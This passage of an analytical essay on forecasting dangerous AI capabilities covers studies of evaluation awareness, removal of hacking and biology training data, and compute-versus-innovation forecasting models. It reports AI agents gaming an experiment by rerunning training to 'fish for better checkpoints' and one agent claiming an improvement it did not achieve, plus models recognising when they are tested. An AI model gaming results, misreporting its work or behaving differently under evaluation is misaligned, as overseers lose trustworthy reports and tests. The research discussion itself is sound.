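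Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorised the prompts. Given the first 60% of a question, the Qwen models completed the rest no more accurately than the other families. The prompts were also harder for every model to predict than similar ones from the same collection, whereas memorisation would have made them easier. Qwen may still have a more general familiarity with writing about AI tests, but these checks weaken the case for leaving it out.

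The best layer also changed with model size, from close to the end of the network in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models to the first layer in the 14-billion model. The study recorded activations before each layer's attention step, so at the first layer the model has not yet combined information from different tokens, and a probe can use only which tokens a prompt contains. The probe's score of 0.754 there shows that the test prompts and the real ones differ in vocabulary, but it does not show whether the model has recognised a test. It therefore does not support Manek's suggestion that larger models may represent the whole context of a prompt earlier.

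### Size against instruction tuning

Nayan and colleagues tested the most models, 37 from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In their main experiment, they asked every model to judge whether each of 500 chat transcripts came from a test or real use. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer performed close to chance. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

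Across all the models, AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 in models of the same family and size. On the overall trend, a model would have to be 5 to 270 times larger to gain as much. Having the Qwen3 models reason before answering made no reliable difference.

This shows that training matters more than size for answering the question, but answering it may not be the same as recognising a test. A model without instruction tuning often answers direct questions badly, whatever it has picked up from the text. The probe results in the same study support this explanation. Nayan and colleagues probed a model both with and without instruction tuning in 11 cases, and the best score was higher with tuning in four and lower in seven.

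### Tests that look like tests

Most benchmark questions have a recognisable format, such as four lettered options, and people rarely write to a chatbot that way. A model or probe can therefore tell benchmark questions from users' questions by format alone. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by varying format and context separately. Another AI model rewrote real users' questions as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue test served as test prompts in a casual format. Devbunova then trained two probes on Llama's activations, one using the usual contrast between benchmark questions and users' questions, and the other using all four kinds of prompt.

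| Prompts | Source | Usual probe: called a test | Balanced probe: called a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual dialogue lines | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' questions | Real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' questions in benchmark format | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was detecting format. Rewriting users' questions in a formal, academic style had almost no effect on its output, so it was responding to structure rather than tone.

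The balanced probe looks much better, but all its casual test prompts came from one data set that was also used to train it, so it may have learned to recognise that data set. Neither probe classed any of 920 harmful requests from two well-known safety benchmarks as a test, although safety researchers care most about this kind of test.

When Nayan and colleagues asked models directly about Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, most of the apparent ability disappeared. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 on chat transcripts to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. The best score was 0.622, from a Gemma 3 model with only 1 billion parameters. Probes did better than direct questions here, scoring between 0.63 and 0.75 on ten Gemma models, again with no clear trend with size.

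Some of these may not have been mistakes. Someone given a question with four lettered options would reasonably guess that it came from a test, even if a chatbot user had originally asked it. The label "real use" describes the question's origin, but the rewriting removed much of the evidence of it.

Size may change which cues a model uses to recognise a test, and its overall score could stay the same even as those cues change. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to explain their judgements. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details. In models with around 12 billion, the share was about 60%, and most of the other reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or reasoning about the purpose of the prompt. A model's explanation may not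 reflect how it reached its answer, but a second method gave a consistent result. In the smaller of two Phi-3 models, 5% of the tokens accounted for about 70% of the influence on its judgement, compared with about 45% in the larger one.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers chose. Suppose that size has no effect, but developers of larger models do more effective post-training. One family has models of 1 and 4 billion parameters that both score 0.60, another has models of 8 and 14 billion that score 0.67, and a third has models of 30 and 70 billion that score 0.74. A line fitted through all six rises by about 0.09 for each tenfold increase in size, even though the score doesn't rise with size within any family. To separate the effect of size from that of post-training, researchers need several sizes from each family, preferably trained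 in the same way.

Denser sampling doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Manek's study and the one by Nayan's team differ even on the same models. Their probe scores for Llama 3.2 nearly match, at 0.873 and 0.860 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.694 and 0.696 for the 3-billion one. But between the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, the score fell in Manek's study, while in Nayan's it rose from 0.687 to 0.707 with instruction tuning and from 0.675 to 0.755 without it.

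Nayan and colleagues' results also partly support the original claim. In instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, the best probe score rose from 0.680 at 1 billion parameters to 0.755 at 4 billion and 0.810 at 12 billion. Half of the ten models Chaudhary and colleagues named were from the Gemma 3 family. Without instruction tuning, the scores at the same sizes were 0.761, 0.773 and 0.696, so the upward trend depended on instruction tuning as well as size.

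The scoring method matters at least as much. All three studies report the best layer's score. When Nayan and colleagues averaged over layers, the probes were close to chance in most models, so the result depends heavily on one favourable layer, chosen with the same prompts that supply the score. How researchers build the probe can matter even more. On Gemma 2 9B, the usual method scored 0.707 at best, while a classifier trained on examples from the Situational Awareness Dataset itself scored 0.996. Chaudhary and colleagues found that a GPT-OSS model's score also changed substantially with the template that marks where each speaker's turn begins.

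If these methods measured the same ability, models that did well on one should do well on the others. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. Models that were better at classifying chat transcripts were less affected by changes in how a harmful request was framed. Transcript scores did not correlate significantly with scores on the format-balanced prompts or with the probe results.

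The same mismatch appears within single models. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probed six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and found a best AUROC above 0.7 in each. They also had another AI model check the answers to 1,000 test prompts for any mention of being in a test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no such mention, and the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce one.

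### Reports on the largest models

The open models in these studies are far less capable than the leading ones. Developers of leading models rarely publish the models' sizes and give outsiders little access to their activations, so most of the evidence on these models comes instead from how often their written reasoning mentions that they may be in a test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate rose to 50.6%, so longer reasoning can raise this measure without any change in the model's size or training. Partly because of these rates, Apollo concluded that the low level of misbehaviour it had seen was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

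In a more realistic test, OpenAI had Astra continue more than 54,000 real internal coding tasks, with another AI model simulating the results of its actions. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which a mixture of models had done. The higher rate in the simulation suggests that evaluation awareness partly reflects real differences between a test and actual use.

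Anthropic's models do not mention being in a test steadily more often as they become more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, reports that it did so significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for the more capable Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported a rate in line with previous models. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, often mentioned being in a test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it withheld the full results of one set of tests because Haiku had mentioned being tested in all three scenarios.

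A model's writing can also understate what it has detected. In one long simulated conversation, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into text, and the translation described the exchange as a graded exercise. The possibility of a test appeared in the model's written reasoning only much later. The translations may be wrong, but the example is a reason not to treat a model's silence about being tested as proof that it hasn't detected the test.

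*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used direct questions to compare 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with engineers, doctoral students and high-school pupils on 13 abilities. The median model beat all three groups at only one ability, judging whether a text came from testing, training or real use. This seems to contradict the human lead that Nayan and colleagues reported, but *AwarenessBench* tested generally stronger models and asked different questions. Its human comparison used only 153 questions, or about a dozen for each ability.

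### Which ability depends on what

"Evaluation awareness" covers several abilities that seem to have different preconditions. Models with only 1 billion parameters internally represent the difference between benchmark questions and ordinary chat, and pretraining on ordinary web text is probably enough to produce this ability. It is a good candidate for a convergent outcome, but it may only be sensitivity to format and vocabulary. Answering a direct question about the difference depends much more on instruction tuning. Only models that reason in writing can mention a possible test in their reasoning, and how often they do so varies with how long they reason and how realistic the test is.

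For safety testing, the most important ability is recognising a test that closely resembles real use. Researchers have measured this ability least well, so nobody can yet say whether it comes with scale. Which precondition to look for depends on how we define recognising a test.

Heidari and colleagues' results bear on the earlier conjecture that situational awareness requires learning from data produced by a model's own actions. They probed Olmo 3 models at each stage of training. The distinction between tests and real use was already present after pretraining, became clearer after the model learned to imitate example answers, and then stayed about the same. So a model apparently does not need to learn from its own actions to have the broad version of evaluation awareness. The conjecture could still be right about a narrower version, because the prompts in this experiment differed in format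 as well as context.

A better experiment would be to train models of several sizes with the same recipe, save a copy of each after every training stage, and test all the copies on prompts that look alike but differ in whether they come from a test. Heidari and colleagues had copies from each stage but only two sizes, and Manek had six sizes of Qwen but only one copy of each.

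## Hacking and biology skills after the relevant training data is removed

Governments and AI companies already consider it dangerous for a model to be able to break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers have removed the training material on each subject, a suspected precondition for the ability, and tested what the models could still do. The model tested on hacking still solved most of its tasks, while the models tested on biology did no better than guessing on one test of specialised facts.

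### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly three trillion parameters. At first it was available only through Moonshot's own services, but the company promised to publish the weights by 4 November so that anyone could download and modify them. Moonshot describes the model on the Kimi blog as a version of its earlier model, K3, with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work.

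As this post-training increased, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more carefully selected text. Moonshot removed the security material and tasks before the public release but kept the general programming material. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid extending what the most capable hacking models could do.

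Moonshot also tested a version trained with the security data left in. Comparisons like this are rare. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left some genomes out of its training data, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how the model would have performed with them.

Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to produce a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

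| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |

All four percentages match, after rounding, a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has only 21 tasks. If so, K3 solved 7, the released model 17, and the version with security data 19. The two-task gap between the last two could easily be chance, and the true effect of removing the security data could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 30 percentage points. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is much too large to dismiss as chance.

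The strongest finding is therefore that most of the improvement over K3 did not need the data that Moonshot removed. It did not need a larger model either, since K3 and K3.1 Pro are about the same size. Maier takes the result to mean that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That slightly overstates the case, because the original reinforcement learning included security tasks, but it may fairly describe the released version.

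The comparison isolates the effect of removing security data late in training, but it can't show what would happen if a model had never seen any. K3.1 Pro was built on K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. Britain's and America's AI testing institutes found something similar with ExploitBench, a separate test of turning a known flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). K3 may already have been "potentiated", the term Lenski's group used for citrate, so that further practice at ordinary programming was enough to bring the skill out.

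### Models that never read the biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed the relevant material before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter transformers from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One used the full data set, and the others used filtered versions.

To build the filter, the researchers had another AI model list specialised terms from about 24,000 documents on subjects related to biological threats. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strict version removed every flagged document. The milder version did the same for pretraining, but for the last 50 billion tokens it passed flagged documents to a classifier trained to separate worrying texts from ordinary biology. The classifier cleared almost half of them for use in training. Running the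 classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but tend to go with hazardous knowledge. The test has a serious flaw, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and the researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50%. They therefore made two harder versions. For one, they dropped every question that other AI models could answer from the choices alone. For the other, they showed the model each answer separately and compared the probabilities it gave them.

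On the version of the test where models could not compare the answer choices, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the other version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models with certain post-training safeguards. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects outside biology.

The gap also largely persisted when O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subjects. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles alone quickly disabled one such safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models' scores. This suggests that the safeguard had only suppressed knowledge the model still contained, while the filtered models had never learned it.

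However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to do a little of this training could probably do much more. They expect getting good data to be harder.

Filtering made much less difference when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the summary, because they lacked certain facts but could still read a technical passage and use it.

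### Does filtering work on larger models?

Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering became more useful as models grew, at least among small models, even though larger models might learn more from the material a filter misses. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For some models they removed whole medical documents from the training data, and for others only the individual medical tokens.

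For each filtered model, the researchers estimated how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical papers equally well. At the largest size, the factor was about 30 when they removed whole documents and more than 7,000 when they removed individual tokens. Both factors grew with scale because the filtered models' loss on medical text had a smaller scaling exponent, the same effect that separated the LSTM from the transformer. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but they did not get noticeably worse at biology or other subjects.

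The models' training compute varied only by a factor of about 100, so the figure of 7,000 seems to rely on extending the unfiltered models' curve well below the smallest model. The upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact number, but it may not continue in models a thousand times larger.

The difference between 30 and 7,000 shows how much small amounts of leftover data can matter. A document mostly about something else may still contain a few useful medical sentences, and a filter that judges whole documents will often let it through. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents.

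Medicine is a common subject on the web, so knowledge doesn't have to be rare for filtering to work. It seems more important that the relevant text can be separated from the rest and that a model can't work out the missing facts from what remains.

Filtering is less successful at removing tendencies. In earlier experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a few documents, but can be rude or obliging without precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Hacking is an ability, but like a tendency, it may be hard to filter out because many different kinds of text contribute to it.

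### Why hacking might survive

A model that can interpret unfamiliar code, work out what it does with unexpected input and repeatedly test guesses already has many of the skills needed to find a security flaw. Developers can't remove those skills without ruining the model's ability to program. By contrast, a model that was never trained on a particular finding about a virus usually can't deduce it from general biology. On this explanation, hacking is conditionally convergent, with strong programming ability as its main precondition, while recall of specialised biology is contingent on the right documents being in the training data.

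If that is right, hacking scores should rise along with general programming scores. Moonshot's figures fit this only loosely. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long programming jobs, about 5 points above K3's 55.95%. On the hacking test, the released model gained 48 points by solving ten more of the 21 tasks. Some of that difference could come from all-or-nothing scoring, which can turn a modest gain in reliability into a large jump in score. The hacking tasks may also be similar in difficulty, so that many came within reach at once. But a 5-point gain in programming does not obviously explain such a large gain in hacking.

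Incomplete filtering is a strong alternative explanation. Ordinary software projects are full of bug reports, repairs and comments explaining why somebody added a safety check, and a model can learn a good deal about security from these even though they don't look like security material. The reinforcement learning may also have included debugging tasks that were close to hacking but not labeled as hacking. K3's original pretraining would have contributed too.

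Moonshot could tell these explanations apart by training several versions with increasingly strict filters. If leftover material is responsible, the hacking score should keep falling as the filter gets stricter, while the ordinary programming score stays about the same. If general skill is responsible, the hacking score should level off, then fall only when the programming score does.

The biology and hacking experiments also differ in much besides their subjects:

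| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | nearly 3 trillion | 6.9 billion |
| Data removed from | mid-training and reinforcement learning | pretraining and mid-training |
| Test | producing a working attack, given the source code and a hint | answering factual questions from memory |
| Result after removal | 81% | chance on one version of the test |

The kind of test may matter most. Moonshot gave its model much of the information it needed, and when O'Brien and colleagues did the same, their filtered models also performed well, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. K3.1 Pro might do badly if asked to recall the details of past attacks, a test that Moonshot's figures don't cover. To find out how much the subject matters, researchers would have to remove both hacking and biology from the same model's training data from the start, then test it on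 each subject with and without reference material.

The biology result is also narrow, because WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as using tools and interpreting images. Planning a long project and working out why an experiment failed draw on general reasoning, much as hacking draws on programming. Filtering out biology papers would probably leave most of that reasoning intact. A model with a search engine could also look up some of the missing facts, although its user could too.

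## What the cases imply for forecasting

Forecasters first have to decide what a dangerous capability depends on before they can predict when AI systems will gain it, because trends in computing power predict some capabilities well and others hardly at all.

### Matching the forecast to the cause

If a capability comes with scale, forecasters have to estimate how much compute it takes and when developers will have that much. Carrying out a long series of simple steps is the best candidate for such a capability among the cases so far. Better methods bring the date forward by reducing the compute needed. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues use the falling cost of reaching a given test score to estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates, and all three imply that the compute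 needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times as much compute as the largest current training run, using current methods. If developers' compute grows 4.1-fold a year, they will reach that level in about 4.9 years. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, the combined growth is about 12-fold a year and the wait falls to 2.8 years. The growth rates are fairly well known, but the compute multiple, here 1,000, is a guess for most dangerous capabilities.

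If the capability needs an innovation that nobody has made yet, the forecaster has to estimate how often such innovations occur. The simplest assumption is a constant rate of λ per year, under which the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−λT). With λ at 0.1, or one innovation a decade on average, the chance over three years is 26%.

Forecasters should watch for the precondition of a conditionally convergent capability. If hacking skill follows from general programming skill, programming scores give some warning of it. If reliable reports of internal disturbances follow from preference training, any developer that starts using preference training should expect them. Forecasters may not get much notice from the precondition, though. Citrate use took weeks to evolve in some of Van Hofwegen's cultures, and a developer can add a training stage faster than that.

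### A mixed forecast

Usually nobody knows which of these descriptions is right, so a forecaster has to combine them. Let w be the probability that scale alone is enough, and p the chance that enough compute arrives in time. If scale is not enough, the capability has to wait for an innovation. The forecast is then:

P = w·p + (1 − w)(1 − e^(−λT))

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that scale alone is enough to produce a dangerous capability and a 40% chance that an innovation is needed. Suppose also that the compute has a 90% chance of arriving within three years, and that the innovation arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year, which gives it about a 26% chance over the same period. The chance of the capability arriving within three years is then about 64% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.26).

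The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input (starting value) | Low value | Forecast | High value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on scale alone (60%) | 30% | 45% | 90% | 84% |
| Chance that the compute arrives (90%) | 60% | 46% | 99% | 70% |
| Innovations per year (0.1) | 0.03 | 57% | 0.3 | 78% |

The weight on scale matters most here. Changing it by ten percentage points moves the forecast by 6.4 points, while a tenfold range in the innovation rate moves it by only about 20. But for someone who puts just 20% on scale alone, the same tenfold range takes the forecast from 25% to 65%. The pace of research therefore matters a great deal to the forecast if you expect a new paradigm, and little if you expect scale to be enough.

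The forecaster should also update the weight on scale as evidence comes in. Three years without the capability had a 10% chance if scale is enough and a 74% chance if it isn't, so that outcome should lower the weight on scale from 60% to about 17%. If someone publishes the missing innovation next month, and the chance of enough compute is 90% with or without it, the forecast rises from 64% to about 90%.

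Even as an illustration, the formula leaves out some important things. Innovations take time to have an effect. If the delay is a year, only two of the three years count and the forecast drops to 61%. A training run may also fail to produce the skill by chance, which should lower p a little. More seriously, the two routes aren't separate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) argue that research on model design mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, since big training runs become unstable or run out of memory without it. On that view, "scale alone" has always depended on a supply of innovations, and anyone who extrapolates compute is assuming that the supply will continue.

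### Estimating the rate

The innovation rate is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on what counts as an innovation. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of the efficiency gain they reconstructed to two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Two innovations in the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 suggest a rate of about 0.18 a year, but with so few events, any rate from 0.02 to 0.66 is statistically plausible. The mixed forecast is 57% at the lowest of these rates and 88% at the highest. Even these forecasts may be too high, because a given capability may need one particular innovation, which might not have been either of those two.

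A looser definition gives a much higher rate. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in just two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with eight modern chips. The original transformer experiments ran on a single machine. A shortage of compute therefore doesn't seem to have delayed most of these ideas. However, Barnett counted only published experiments, and failed attempts may have used far more compute. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required also grew about 2.5-fold a year.

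Many of the gains came from steady work on data. Patel and Han took the public model recipes and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations. Newer data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of threefold a year. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and some gains grow with scale, so the difference isn't surprising. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text. Progress of this kind comes in many small steps and is easier to extrapolate than a rare invention. Forecasts should therefore include it in the compute trend and use λ only for changes that no trend would produce.

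### Scaling or a new paradigm

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for the scaling side in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. The more specific scaling hypothesis holds that networks much like the present ones will gain the abilities they still lack if developers make them larger and train them on more data. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a current version in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which describes most AI techniques as ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

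Someone can accept Sutton's bitter lesson and still think that dangerous capabilities depend mostly on an innovation that hasn't been made yet. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton was sceptical of language models because they learn from what people wrote and not from the results of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

Other researchers think something specific is missing but disagree about what. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that predicting text is the wrong task, and that a system needs an internal model of the physical world in which it can try out plans. He left Meta in late 2025 to build such a system. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, expects a different paradigm, in which systems work more like the brain and keep learning as they go. In 2025 he argued that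 such a system might need surprisingly little compute. If so, developers already have enough compute, and the capability could arrive very soon after the idea, with no warning from the compute trend.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has partly changed position. He had long argued that language models mostly retrieve patterns they have memorised and can't adapt to new problems. After OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC test in December 2024, he called it a genuine breakthrough, but credited its new way of searching for an answer rather than more pretraining. He changed his view more on how soon a method beyond pretraining would arrive than on whether one was needed.

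The evidence since then supports parts of both positions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 predicted text only slightly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that general measures of capability began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, which recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on. A forecaster in 2023 who extrapolated from pretraining alone would have missed most of the later progress.

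This supports the people who said scale wasn't enough. But the missing piece turned out to be an addition to the existing networks, and it arrived within two years of GPT-4 without a new design. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles also rose by about 70 points in eight months. Tests of learning on the job still give some support to the view that a new paradigm is needed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test based on a complex board game, in which models struggled to improve through repeated play. Learning in this way is close to the ability that Byrnes and Sutton think is missing, although a single game is weak evidence that only a new paradigm could supply it.

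### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Scaling laws would suggest the opposite. Suppose the loss is L = L₀ + aC^(−α), where L₀ is the floor and C is effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods). If C grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall gets smaller. Making the loss fall seven times as fast from the same level requires raising the yearly growth factor to the seventh power. If effective compute had been growing threefold a year, it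 would now have to grow about 2,200-fold a year, which is absurd, but if it had been growing only 1.5-fold, 17-fold would be enough.

The speed-up looks extraordinary only if OpenAI's pretraining was progressing normally beforehand, and it probably wasn't. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power it already had. According to the fitted lines, the loss fell by roughly 0.07 in the three years or so before the break and 0.12 in the nine months after it. The average over the whole period is about 0.05 a year, so the recent pace is around three times the average.

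The alternative is that OpenAI's methods now follow a better curve, perhaps because AI is helping to find them. The fast pace could then continue, whereas a backlog can only be used once. Several more models would help to distinguish the two explanations. The break may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A model trained on more code would also do better on this test without improving as much elsewhere. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concludes more modestly that pretraining can still produce gains, which holds under either explanation for the speed-up. This should make forecasters more confident that enough effective compute will arrive, but it has much less bearing on whether scale alone is enough.

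### Can AI raise the rate of innovation?

Epoch AI directly tested whether AI agents could invent a training method (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on graphics chips and asked for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong recent one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had internet access or had seen the paper describing the existing technique.

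Sol got 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time, because its technique made training much slower. Even that 15% came largely from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although Fable 5 claimed one in its write-up. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs to get lucky results, exploiting the chance variation that makes single experiments hard to trust. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

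The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up. Neither matched the original result, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

This result comes from one task and one invention, and most human researchers would also fail to match a good paper on demand. It can't give a value for λ, but it does suggest that AI agents working alone added little to the supply of new training methods in mid-2026. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also finds that agents lack creativity and judgement, but notes that more targeted training might change this.

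AI seems to find small improvements more easily than deep ones. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* looks at a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One deep contribution, a new optimiser called Muon, came from people and cut training time by 21%. In protein research, AI wrote a program for a common calculation that ran over 15% faster than the best human version. Experts judged its strategy similar to the best human ones but better executed. If this pattern holds, AI will raise p by speeding up the steady efficiency gains, and leave λ much as it was.

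*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found no clear acceleration in seven long-running records of algorithmic efficiency, although mathematics and the discovery of software flaws had sped up. One of the seven, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since fallen sharply. It measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, and decades of effort had brought it down to about 2.37. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it to 9/4, a result outside researchers have since re-proved. In November the company released a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). The proof concerns very large matrices, so it may not make AI training any cheaper. But it is a deep result in algorithms,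 and a forecaster who had treated the August finding as a limit on AI would have been wrong within three months.

Evidence from inside the companies is harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, as use of its coding agent grew. OpenAI's compute supply also grew, so the agent can't account for the whole increase. At Anthropic, METR estimated that scores on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably driven much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence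 METR had found most informative from its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted the same innovation at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If heavy use of reinforcement learning caused both accelerations, the innovation took about a year to spread to a second developer, and the growth rate should now hold steady. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration, growth should keep getting faster as the assistants improve.

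### Predicting skills from loss

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes one of the best forecasting successes. The company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But larger models had been doing worse on a test of whether models judge a bet by its odds or its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

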